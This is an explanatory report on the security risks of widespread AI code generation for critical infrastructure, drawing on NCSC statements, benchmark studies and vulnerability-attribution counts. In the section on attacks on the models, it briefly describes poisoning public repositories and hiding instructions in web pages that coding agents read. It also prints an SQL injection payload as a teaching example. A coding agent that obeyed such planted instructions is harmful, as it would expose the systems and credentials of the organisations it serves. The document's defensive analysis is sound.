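# Security risks of widespread AI adoption in critical technology infrastructure

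## The argument and the terms it uses

Some security practitioners argue that when a country's companies and public bodies let artificial intelligence (AI) write and run their software, the computer systems the country depends on become easier to break. They are concerned about critical technology infrastructure, meaning the computing, network and control systems whose failure would interrupt essential services such as power, payments, air traffic, communications or defence. In their view, careless code in one firm is mostly that firm's problem, but the risk spreads if most firms take code from the same few AI models faster than anyone can check it. The same mistake may then be in many systems at once, with no single firm well placed to notice.

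### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, presented one of the weightier versions of the argument on 24 March 2026. That day its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke at the RSA Conference, an annual security industry gathering in San Francisco, and the NCSC published a companion post on AI-generated code by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. AI-generated code means code that a language model wrote, even if a person later edited it. Chismon argued that such code currently poses "intolerable risks" for many organisations, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *RSA Conference*. He also saw "glimpses of a new paradigm" in it, because experienced developers could get far more done.

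Horne's complaint was largely about the software people already write by hand, which he called "consistently vulnerable". ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* cites the agency's research, which found that the number of defects per line of code has stayed roughly flat while the amount of source code in systems doubles about every 42 months. The code, and the defects in it, therefore grow by about 22% a year. At a constant defect rate, AI would increase the number of defects faster just by speeding up the writing of code, even if its code were no worse than people's.

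Chismon expected adoption to rise anyway, for business reasons. Companies rent much of their software over the internet (software as a service) and leave hosting, maintenance and security to the vendor. AI tools now make it cheap to build a "bespoke enough" substitute in-house, and the NCSC cited anecdotes of developers doing so in hours, according to The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*. A firm that does this must also handle security itself, and it may not have the staff to do so.

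The post proposed six safeguards. Coding tools should write secure code by default, and buyers should be able to verify where a model came from, to rule out planted backdoors. AI should review all code, including code written by people. Hosting platforms should contain the damage from bad code. AI should also take over routine hygiene such as documentation and tests. Finally, "deterministic" controls should use fixed rules to limit what a program may do, rather than rely on one AI to restrain another. Chismon thought that with all this in place, AI code might end up more locked down than the best products on sale today, though the agency admitted that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce" to get there. "Intolerable" therefore described present practice in many organisations and was not a forecast for the country. Horne advised seizing the opportunity and building the safeguards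 quickly.

*The VibeSec Reckoning*, a May 2026 essay on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, goes further and argues that rapid AI-assisted coding "creates systemic security exposure" across industries. Some of its statistics support this claim less strongly than they appear to. For example, it reports that 78% of codebases contain vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, but that figure covers codebases in general and does not separate code written by AI from code written by people.

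An early and more careful statement came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, in November 2024. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, sorted the risks into three kinds:

- Insecure output. Almost half of the snippets they collected from five models of early 2024 contained bugs, though they had chosen prompts likely to provoke them. They also worried about misplaced trust: in a 2023 industry survey of 537 technology workers and managers, 76% thought AI code more secure than human code.
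- Attacks on the models. An attacker can plant code in the public repositories from which models learn, so that a model later recommends a malicious component. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page that the model reads while it works. Broad access to a company's internal systems makes either trick more damaging.
- Effects further downstream. Today's AI output ends up in public repositories and becomes training material for later models. If AI tools favour certain mistakes, those mistakes could become commonplace. How this will affect future models Ji and colleagues called unknown. They put two more worries under this head: a growing stock of code that somebody will have to rewrite, and the loss of staff who now do the reviewing and patching.

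Ji and colleagues also used the word "systemic", but qualified it with "may". They expected large, well-funded organisations to cope better with the risk than those short of money and staff, which matters wherever a small utility runs an essential service. They counted finding and fixing flaws among the possible benefits.

### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit. For example, one task in the CSET test required the model to write a function that takes a number and returns the item at that position in a list, or −1 if the position does not exist. If the model leaves out the check that the position exists, the C programming language does not stop the program from reading past the end of the list and returning whatever comes next in the computer's memory, which might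 be a password.

Programmers call this mistake an out-of-bounds read. It is CWE-125 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard list of types of software weakness, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A CWE is a category of mistake, and a mistake becomes a vulnerability only where an attacker can use it. The faulty function does no harm in a private script that only its author runs, but an attacker can use it in a payment server that accepts numbers from strangers.

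Once somebody finds such a flaw in a particular product and reports it, it can receive an entry, called a CVE, in a different public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Thousands of CVEs may be instances of one CWE. Laboratory tests of AI models usually count weaknesses in sample code, whereas the CVE catalogue records flaws found in real products, so one count can't be converted into the other. Flaws in a tool that a company builds for its own use normally get no CVE, however bad they are, which matters for Chismon's prediction.

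A patch is a change to deployed software that removes a flaw, but it can also introduce a new one. It protects nobody until the people who run the software install it, and attackers regularly exploit flaws before that happens. Some machines cannot be patched at all. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* reports that the NCSC said this of equipment whose makers no longer support it. The owners have to replace such equipment or bring it back into support.

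### Software from other people's parts

Hardly anyone writes a program from scratch. A developer who needs to encrypt a message or read a spreadsheet downloads a package of ready-made code from a public registry. That package relies on other packages, written by people the developer has never heard of. The developer then uses other people's tools to turn the code into a working program, which often runs on a rented server. The software supply chain is all the outside libraries, tools, build systems and services that an organisation uses to build and run its software.

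The arrangement saves an enormous amount of work. However, a flaw in one popular package reaches every product that contains it, and an attacker can get into a company through software the company chose to install. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that attackers published more than 454,000 malicious packages to open-source registries in 2025, 75% more than the year before.

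AI enters this chain at two points. Code written by a model is another outside component, and the model often selects which other components to fetch. Ji and colleagues noted that the components it selects may be outdated, malicious or nonexistent.

### Vibe coding, supervised agents and how many people use them

Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI model and accepting the code with little or no human review. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and installs packages, whereas earlier tools only suggested text. The terms are easy to confuse because people often vibe-code with an agent, and because some press reports of Horne's speech used "vibe coding" for all AI-assisted programming.

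Two developers can give the same agent the same request and handle the resulting code differently. One reads each change, runs tests, and uses static analysis, which automatically inspects code for known bad patterns without running it. The other tries the finished program, sees that it works, and releases it. Both have produced AI-generated code, but they differ in verification, the work of establishing that code does what it should and nothing harmful. Ji and colleagues thought in 2024 that most AI code in professional settings probably went through some built-in testing, so figures for AI use don't measure how much code goes unchecked.

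In the latest Census Bureau figures, 25.0% of US establishments used AI and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months, according to a Goldman Sachs note from early December cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share using AI was above 60%. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover use "in any business function", so earlier figures aren't comparable. After that change, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports 17% to 20% for December 2025 to early May 2026, so the rise since then is real and fairly gradual. In these figures, a firm that drafts its advertisements with AI counts the same as one that ships AI-written code.

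Developers have adopted AI much more widely. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 30,900 of them in the summer of 2026. Of these, 65.9% used coding assistants or agents, and 17.2% used no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least once a week and 68% did so daily, as the Japanese trade site @IT reported in *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地* (2026). Part of the gap must come from whom each company asked. Anyone may answer the Stack Overflow survey, so its respondents are volunteers and not a random sample, as Our World in Data points out in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The evidence supports only a rough estimate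 that between two-thirds and nine-tenths of developers use AI coding tools.

Most of that use is probably supervised at work. In a smaller Stack Overflow survey of April 2026, 37% of respondents used agents daily, up from 14% in 2025, and Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes the agents as still mostly monitored. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports a JetBrains finding that 58% of developers now spend more time reviewing AI output. Developers may slightly overstate their own diligence, so these figures are better evidence of what they think they should do than of what they do. There are also signs of the shift that Chismon predicted. @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) reports that among Stack Overflow's respondents who build software in-house with AI, 54% make products for customers and 19% aim to replace a vendor.

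### The argument in six steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. AI models write code that contains exploitable flaws.
2. The output of code grows faster than the capacity for verification.
3. Many organisations share the same flaws and the same suppliers.
4. AI tools are themselves a way in for attackers.
5. Essential services depend on the software that results.
6. Therefore the mass adoption of AI in software is a national security concern.

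Premises 1 and 2 support the argument together, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a company writes a million lines of code a year with one exploitable flaw in every 10,000 lines, its code contains 100 flaws. Its reviewers can read a million lines a year and catch 80% of the flaws in what they read, so 20 flaws reach the public. If AI then doubles the output at the same quality, there are 200 flaws. The reviewers can read only half the code and catch 80 flaws, so 120 reach the public, six times as many as before. Even if the AI makes half as many mistakes per line as people did, 60 flaws reach the public, three times the original number. That number returns to 20 only if the company also expands its checking or the model improves a good deal more.

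Premise 3 matters because a flaw shared by many firms is easier to exploit at scale than many unrelated flaws. An attacker who wants to break into a thousand firms must work out a separate attack for each if their flaws are unrelated, but can reuse much of the work from the first break-in if they share one flaw. Engineers use the term common-mode failure when many systems fail at the same time through one shared cause. This can happen without an attacker, for example when a shared supplier issues a faulty update.

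Premise 4 does not depend on code quality. An agent that wrote flawless programs would still hold passwords and be able to run commands, and an attacker who could steer it would have the same access. Anyone who expects better models to solve the whole problem therefore still needs to address this premise.

Premise 5 extends the argument from ordinary business software to essential services. Hostile actors are clearly interested in these services. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting UK critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% of them had links to states. These figures do not show how many of the attackers, if any, got in through AI-written code. An in-house substitute for a rented sales database is also very different from operational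 technology, the computers that control physical processes in power stations and water works. The conclusion needs evidence that AI-written code, or a supplier that relies on it, reaches such systems.

According to the main opposing view, AI does write flawed code, but it also finds and fixes flaws, both its own and those made by people, faster than it adds them. If so, mass adoption will eventually make essential services harder to break, and using AI to check and strengthen code before release, as New Zealand's NCSC suggests in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, is an early step towards that.

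## How often AI models write insecure code

AI models sometimes write code with exploitable flaws. Published estimates of how often this happens range from about 5% to about 75% of outputs, and much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers count.

In this section, an insecure output is a piece of AI-generated code that contains at least one of the weaknesses a test looks for. The test may miss other weaknesses, and not every weakness it finds is a vulnerability.

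### Four ways of counting

- Flaws per task. Researchers set a model some programming tasks and report the share on which its code contains a weakness. The remaining share is the security pass rate. Most headline figures are of this kind.
- Flaws per file. Researchers take a collection of existing files and report the share with at least one weakness. Schreiber and Tippe did this for 7,703 files in public repositories that carried signs of AI authorship, and found weaknesses in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python, according to Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*.
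- Flaws per line. This is the number of flaws divided by the amount of code.
- Flaws relative to a person. Researchers compare a model's code with human code that does the same job.

Comparisons of AI and human code can give different results per function and per line. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, ran a scanner over Python functions by a Chinese model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and over human functions written to the same descriptions. It flagged 5.7% of the model's functions and 5.6% of the human ones. But the model's functions were only about half as long, so its code had roughly twice as many flagged functions per line. The per-function rate is more relevant to a firm that wants a fixed list of jobs done, and the per-line rate to one that measures its risk by the size of its codebase.

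### One flaw in two lines

Suppose that a shop's website has to look up a customer by name. The program sends a query to its database, and in Python a model might write the query in either of these ways:

```python
# Joined string: insecure
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Parameter: safe
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

If a visitor types Alice, both versions fetch Alice's record, so both pass a functional test that checks for it. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead, the first version pastes those characters into the query, which then matches every customer whose name is empty or for whom 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the visitor gets the whole table. The second version sends the name separately from the query, so the database searches for a customer with that exact name and finds none.

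The first version is vulnerable to SQL injection (CWE-89). A test with the name O'Brien would fail because the apostrophe breaks the query, but tests that use only names without apostrophes, such as Alice, would not reveal the flaw.

### Veracode's series

Veracode, an American company that sells tools for scanning and repairing code, has given the same 80 tasks to successive generations of models since 2025. The tasks, described in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four security weaknesses, with five tasks for each combination. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing what it should do. Every task has both a safe and an unsafe solution, and the prompt does not mention security. Veracode then checks the result with its own static analysis tool.

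In the first round of Veracode's tests, more than 100 models produced insecure code in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, published in July 2026, put the figure at 44%. Over roughly the same period, the models became almost perfect at writing code that compiles.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Security pass rate, 2026 |
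|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | The program protects data with a method that attackers can break | 87% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | A user's text becomes part of a database command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | A user's text becomes part of a web page and runs as code in another visitor's browser | 15% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | A user's text can forge entries in the program's own records | 12% |

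The average pass rate of 56% therefore describes none of the four. Had Veracode tested only the first two weaknesses, the average would have been about 85%, and with only the last two it would have been about 14%. The headline depends heavily on which weaknesses the company picked. (The four rates in the table average 49% and not 56%, although each weakness has the same number of tasks, so Veracode presumably averaged the two sets of results over different models or outputs.)

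OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best score in the 2026 report, at 68%. The 2026 leaderboard covers only 11 newer models, so it leaves out GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5, which scored 72% and 70% in Veracode (2025). The high scorers of 2025 were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. GPT-5-chat, a version without that process, scored 52%. In 2026, reasoning models averaged 56% and others 51%, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). Model size made almost no difference, and models built for coding did no better than general ones.

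Veracode's 44% figure comes from 80 tasks that can each be completed in an insecure way, so it shouldn't be read as the share of all AI-generated code that is insecure. Much ordinary code never handles passwords, databases or untrusted input. Veracode also tested the models alone, without the agent software, scanners and reviewers that many firms use with them. The company sells products for fixing insecure code and judged the results with its own tool. Its numbers aren't necessarily wrong, but they should be compared with evidence from other sources.

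Tests of this type go back to 2022, when Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 scenarios covering 18 CWEs and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of its suggestions. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) lists some later results. In a 2023 replication of the Copilot study, Majdinasab and colleagues found a rate of about 27%, while Tihanyi and colleagues found that at least 62% of the C code from nine models was vulnerable. Because results vary so much between tasks and languages, the similarity between 40% in 2022 and 44% in 2026 is not evidence that nothing has changed.

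### What scanners miss

A static analysis tool may flag safe code, such as a function that puts a user's text on a web page after another part of the program has sanitized it. It may also miss flaws that match none of its patterns.

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tried to use proof instead of pattern matching to identify insecure code. They gave seven models 500 prompts each, all in areas where security matters, and obtained 3,500 outputs. Their checker flagged 55.8% of them, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. For 1,055 of the findings, the checker also translated the suspect line into a formula and passed it to Z3, a program that searches for numbers that satisfy a formula. Any number Z3 finds is an input that triggers the fault.

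Their standard example is a C program that reserves 4*n* bytes of memory to hold *n* four-byte integers. 32-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2³², so if *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, then 4*n* is computed as 4 instead of 2³² + 4. The program reserves room for one integer and then writes about a billion, overwriting other data in memory. The safe version first checks that *n* is small enough for 4*n* not to wrap around.

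However, the proof holds only under its assumptions. On a 64-bit computer, C does this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, so the same *n* doesn't cause this harm. The attacker must also be able to choose *n*. Blain and Noiseux addressed the general concern by running seven of the flaws in small test programs. Six produced real faults, including a SQL injection that extracted every record from a test database. But the researchers chose the seven flaws themselves, so these results can't validate the other thousand.

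Blain and Noiseux also ran widely used scanners over 90 outputs with proven flaws from an earlier round, and the scanners caught two. If the flaws are as serious as the two researchers think, rates based on scanners are too low for this class of mistake. But part of the gap may reflect different judgments about whether the pattern should be flagged at all. The researchers founded Cobalt AI, whose checker they used, so they have a commercial interest much like Veracode's. The models they tested were older or smaller ones even by the standards of early 2026.

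### Attacking the finished program

A more direct test is to build the program, run it and attack it. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent coding agents this way in October. It took 150 vulnerabilities in real projects, removed the code around each one, and asked an agent to write it again from a description of only what the code should do. Each vulnerability had three versions, with a function, a file or a whole section of the project missing, for a total of 450 tasks in seven languages. Hidden tests then checked whether the new program worked and whether a working attack on the original flaw still succeeded.

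The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack on 25.1% of tasks. For most agents, roughly 70% or more of the working programs were open to attack, and a user who only tried them out would have noticed no problem.

These tasks are even more selective than Veracode's. For the cases that came from public CVEs, Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured those with the longest fixes and the largest codebases. Every task also comes from a place where the original developers left a vulnerability, so their first attempts would score zero on the same measure. The results therefore cannot show that agents are worse than people.

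The best evidence on the trend comes from Endor Labs, another security vendor, which maintains a ranking of coding agents on real-world tasks called the *Agent Security League*. In June 2026 the highest secure score was 24%. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 34.1%, compared with 20.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Compagna, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.4%, according to *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). The leading agents therefore improved a good deal within months, while Veracode's average stayed flat. The two results are compatible because Veracode averages over many models, including weak ones, and tests them without agent software.

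The coding tool a model runs in can affect how secure its code is. When Endor Labs ran Claude Fable 5 in two coding tools, its code was secure 29% of the time in one and 19% in the other. A security score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, tool and task, and buyers who look up only the model's name may be misled.

### Compared with human code

Few of these tests measure how people would do on the same tasks. Improta and colleagues built the largest matched comparison, using 787,562 human-written functions from open-source repositories. Three models each wrote their own version of every function from its description and first line. The scanner Semgrep then examined all the versions, and the table shows the share of functions in which it found at least one weakness.

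| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 Turbo; gpt-oss-20b for C) | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

All the rates are far below Veracode's because these are everyday functions, and most contain no security pitfall. In Python and Java, the models did worse than people, some slightly and others by a wide margin. Much of the gap in Python came from OS command injection, a weakness that lets a user's text end up in a command to the operating system. The scanner found 13,419 cases in the OpenAI model's Python code and 2,243 in the human code.

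In C, by contrast, human-written code had 13,565 findings in the two most serious grades, while each model's code had between 5,941 and 11,491, mainly because it had fewer buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. This result is weakened by the models' shorter functions, which leave fewer places for overflows, and by the roughly 16% of Qwen's C outputs that were empty or malformed, which left the scanner less to find. The models also wrote more race conditions, which are flaws that depend on the order in which two operations happen. Operating systems and much embedded software are written in C, so these results are more relevant to essential services than those for Java web code. They do not support a general claim that AI writes less secure C than people do.

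The models in the table are old, so Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 especially hard tasks. The scanner flagged 30.2% of its functions and 22.7% of the human ones. The gap was clear in Python (28.0% against 15.5%), borderline in C and not statistically significant in Java. They had selected these tasks because the earlier models failed them in similar ways, which probably biases the comparison against any AI model. The human functions also came from published projects, where other people may have reviewed and fixed them, whereas the model had one attempt. Given both disadvantages, a gap of this size suggests that a good model's first draft is somewhat less secure than published human code, at least in Python. The study did not compare the model's code with human first drafts.

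### Why models write insecure code

The most common explanation is that models train on public code, which mixes safe and unsafe examples. *Why LLMs are plateauing*, a TechRadar essay by Veracode's technology chief for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, notes that this code includes WebGoat, a Java program that its makers deliberately filled with flaws to teach security. The essay also attributes the poor results in Java, where the average pass rate in Veracode's tests was 30% against 63% for Python, to old code. Much public Java code dates from before most programmers had heard of SQL injection.

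Security experts working with Wu and colleagues read 20 failed attempts by each agent. They found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability.

A second explanation is that users usually don't mention security in their requests. Someone who asks for a customer lookup rarely adds that the query should use parameters, and code with or without them satisfies the request. Model developers have also rewarded models mainly for code that passes functional tests, which both versions do. This explanation implies that the models could often have avoided the flaw, and the evidence for that is fairly good. Blain and Noiseux gave 89 proven flaws back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70, so ignorance can't be the main reason they wrote those 70.

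Third, the model may lack information that skill can't replace. Wysopal, who co-founded Veracode, makes this point in *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap* about cross-site scripting and log injection, where safety often depends on how data moves between different parts of an application. The results of Wu and colleagues fit this explanation. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts were working and secure where the danger was a memory error, which a careful programmer can prevent with a local check. The figure was 0.7% for information exposure, where the program reveals data that it should withhold, and 2.4% for server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes a server fetch an address that outsiders can't reach. The right behaviour in those cases depends on a policy, such as which staff may see which records, and the description did not state one, so a human contractor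 would also have had to guess or ask.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that letting coding agents read the whole codebase before they write can make this last problem worse. They took 20 functions from real C and C++ projects and removed the part where a known memory flaw had once been. They prepared two copies of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check and one in which it did not. The task was the same in both copies.

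All five agents, including the two newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote secure code less often in the insecure copy. The average drop was 35.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. When asked to review their vulnerable code, the agents spotted the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain it, they mostly said that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. A model's account of its own choices is weak evidence by itself, but the paired design shows the influence of the surrounding code without relying on that account.

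The effect was much smaller when the neighbouring code was unrelated to the task. In 96 tasks that required a separate new web application, insecure neighbouring code lowered the secure share by 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbouring code raised it by 4.4. The same agent may therefore write safer code for an organisation with clean code than for one with a neglected codebase, and the neglected codebase may get worse with each addition. This is a concern for owners of old systems, including many operators of essential services.

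### How far the rate comes down

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for secure code. Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with one added sentence telling the agent to make the code secure. The share of results that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by about 16 points for Qwen3.8-Max and 17 for GLM-5.3, but by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of programs that worked hardly changed. Blain and Noiseux had found far less benefit with older models, where a security instruction cut the share of code flagged as vulnerable from 64.8% to 60.8% and had almost no effect on memory flaws. Newer models seem to respond better to the instruction, but most of their code on these tasks still either didn't work or wasn't secure. Results for information exposure and request forgery stayed among the worst, as one would expect if avoiding these flaws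 depends on a policy that nobody has written down.

More detailed prompts have done better in studies. Surikov cites one study in which telling the model to act as a security-minded programmer cut vulnerabilities by up to 56%, and another that reported a 94.5% reduction from instructions tailored to the weakness at issue. But writing tailored instructions requires knowing which weakness the task is likely to produce, and identifying it is most of the difficulty. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge* describes an attempt to have a model identify the likely risks before the code is written.

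 This 2026 paper reports safer results on complete web applications in all three languages tested, at a modest cost in programs that worked.

Fine-tuning changes the model rather than the prompt, by continuing its training on a small set of secure examples. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues compared it with three prompting strategies, using five models, four languages and ten scenarios from the list of most dangerous weaknesses. Fine-tuning removed the most weaknesses but required the most computing. All four methods could eliminate SQL injection, but none eliminated every weakness across all models. Poor checking of user input was especially hard to eliminate, and some repairs created new flaws of that kind because the code that a model added to clean the input was itself faulty.

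Automatic repair sends a model's first draft back for correction. Surikov had four Claude models write Python code for 26 prompts. A second model reviewed each draft, and the first model then rewrote it. Scanner findings fell by 42%, or by 57% when the first model also received the scanners' reports. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new type of finding. The 57% figure should be treated with caution because the same scanners supplied the reports and measured the result, so any flaw they could not detect was never counted. This process would not fix the memory errors that Blain and Noiseux describe.

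Using models from different makers might help more. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six agents produced working and secure code on 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent. Someone would still have to pick out the secure version, and no agent produced one on the other 56% of tasks. A reviewing model might do better than that, since models often recognise flaws they would have written themselves.

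## Flaws traced to AI in published software

AI models still often fail security tests, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, described their progress in October as slow. Flawed code puts people at risk only once it is in software they use, and some AI-generated code has reached that point. Researchers have traced dozens of published vulnerabilities to AI coding tools. They have not established whether AI-generated code in real products has more flaws than human code, and the available counts are consistent with either answer.

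### Tracing a flaw to its author

The Systems Software & Security Lab at Georgia Tech started the best-known count of such flaws, the Vibe Security Radar, in May 2025. Its founder, Hanqing Zhao, told Infosecurity Magazine that he wanted figures on real vulnerabilities instead of benchmarks (*Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*).

The method relies on Git, the program most open-source projects use to record their history. Git stores each set of changes as a commit, along with the author, the date and a short message.

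One of the team's cases is CVE-2026-32021, a flaw in OpenClaw, a popular AI agent program. Owners could list the IDs of the people allowed to give the agent orders through the messaging app Feishu. But OpenClaw also compared the list with display names, which users choose for themselves, so anyone who took a listed ID as a display name could get in. As the Vibe Security Radar describes its method, the team handles a case like this in five steps:

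1. It collects the advisory, the public notice of the vulnerability, from databases such as the GitHub Advisory Database.
2. It finds the commit that fixed the flaw, either through links in the advisory or by searching GitHub for the CVE number.
3. It traces the flaw back to the commit that introduced it. A Git command called "blame" shows which commit last changed each line, and the team runs it on the code that the fix replaced. In the OpenClaw case, that would be the code that compared display names.
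4. It checks that earlier commit for the signature of any of 40 AI coding tools, such as a line in the message naming Claude as co-author, or a bot's email address. It ignores older bots that only do routine jobs such as updating packages.
5. It checks the cause. A language model reads the fix to work out what was wrong, then judges whether the suspected commit introduced the problem or merely touched the same file. If the model finds no causal link, the team drops the case.

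The third step is error-prone. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, a 2026 paper that builds a test from real vulnerabilities, calls automatic attribution unreliable and notes that AI agents have reduced the problem but not solved it. Often the flaw is a missing check, so the fix only adds lines and leaves no faulty line to trace. In other cases, the last commit to change a line only reformatted it. The causal check can rule out a commit the team wrongly suspects, but it can't find one that the trace missed.

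The fourth step misses every tool that leaves no signature, including Copilot when it suggests code as a developer types. How much researchers miss also depends on which signatures they look for. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to the autumn of 2025. Only 28,154, or 3.3%, came from the tool's own bot account, and most of the rest had a signature in the commit message. The Georgia Tech team checks both places, so it should miss far fewer commits than a search for bot accounts alone. But some developers delete the signatures. Several researchers, including Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Agent or Human?*, are working on ways to recognise an agent's commits without them, and Zhao's team plans to do so from the style of the code.

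### The cases so far

By 20 March 2026, researchers had confirmed 74 flaws traced to AI among 43,849 advisories, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* rates 14 of them critical and 25 high. About 18 dated from 2025, and the researchers found 6 more in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March.

The latest public count, from Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, is 78 cases up to 24 March, 43 of them critical or high severity. The dashboard still showed the same total and end date when Panorama's *Vibe Coding* cited it some time after mid-July. The count therefore does not cover models released since the spring.

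The rise from 6 to 35 in two months doesn't show that AI code became more dangerous. Khosravani and Mockus studied projects with at least one identifiable AI commit between December 2025 and April 2026. In these projects, AI's share of commits rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. A fourfold increase in AI code would produce several times as many flaws even if its quality stayed the same. The monthly numbers are also small.

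Later counts will be even harder to interpret, because the number of published vulnerabilities depends on how hard people look for them. In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. The surge began in April, just after the radar's coverage ends. If the team extended its count to the summer, it would probably find many more cases just because people were searching harder.

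Claude Code wrote the faulty code in 27 of the 35 March cases, Copilot in four and Devin, another coding agent, in two. These counts don't measure which tool is safest, because Claude Code's use was growing fast and, as Zhao points out, it always leaves a signature unless somebody removes it.

Most of the recent cases on the dashboard affect web applications and OpenClaw. The one closest to operational technology is a medium-severity flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, which the team attributes to Devin. On certain small processors, the flaw could let an attacker with physical access to the device extract secret keys. The case shows that flawed AI-generated code can get into a security component for small devices, but it does not show that the code runs in a power station or waterworks.

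Zhao thinks the true number of cases is five to ten times what his team can detect, or roughly 400 to 700 across open-source software. His main example is OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories by March. He believes its developers relied heavily on vibe coding, but they had removed most of the signatures, so his team could confirm only about 20 cases. Securelist's *Vulnerability reports* lists over 200 more CVEs for OpenClaw in the second quarter. One project whose developers delete signatures is a weak basis for estimating the number in all the others, so Zhao's range is best treated as an informed guess.

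Neither the 78 cases nor Zhao's estimate covers closed-source software or firms' in-house tools.

### Is 78 a lot?

The count of 74 means little without an estimate of how many cases to expect. Zhao told The Register that Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. He argued that if AI had caused only 74 of some 50,000 public vulnerabilities, its code would have to be "orders of magnitude safer" than human code, which he did not find credible.

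His comparison exaggerates the gap, because the team can only examine advisories with a traceable fix. Of the 46,831 it had scanned by 24 March, 24% had one. The expected number of cases is then:

- Advisories with a traceable fix: 46,831 × 0.24 ≈ 11,200
- Cases expected if AI wrote 4% of the code and was as risky as people: 11,200 × 0.04 ≈ 450
- Cases found: 78, or about 17% of the expected number

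There are at least three reasons not to conclude from this that AI code is about six times safer than human code.

The first explanation for the shortfall, Zhao's, is missing signatures. It is weaker than it seems, because the 4% figure presumably also comes from signatures. If developers delete signatures equally often from flawed and sound code, the number of visible flaws and the visible share of commits shrink by the same proportion, so the comparison between them doesn't change. Missing signatures explain the shortfall only if they are more common in flawed code, as OpenClaw might suggest, or if the 4% figure comes from a more complete search than the radar's.

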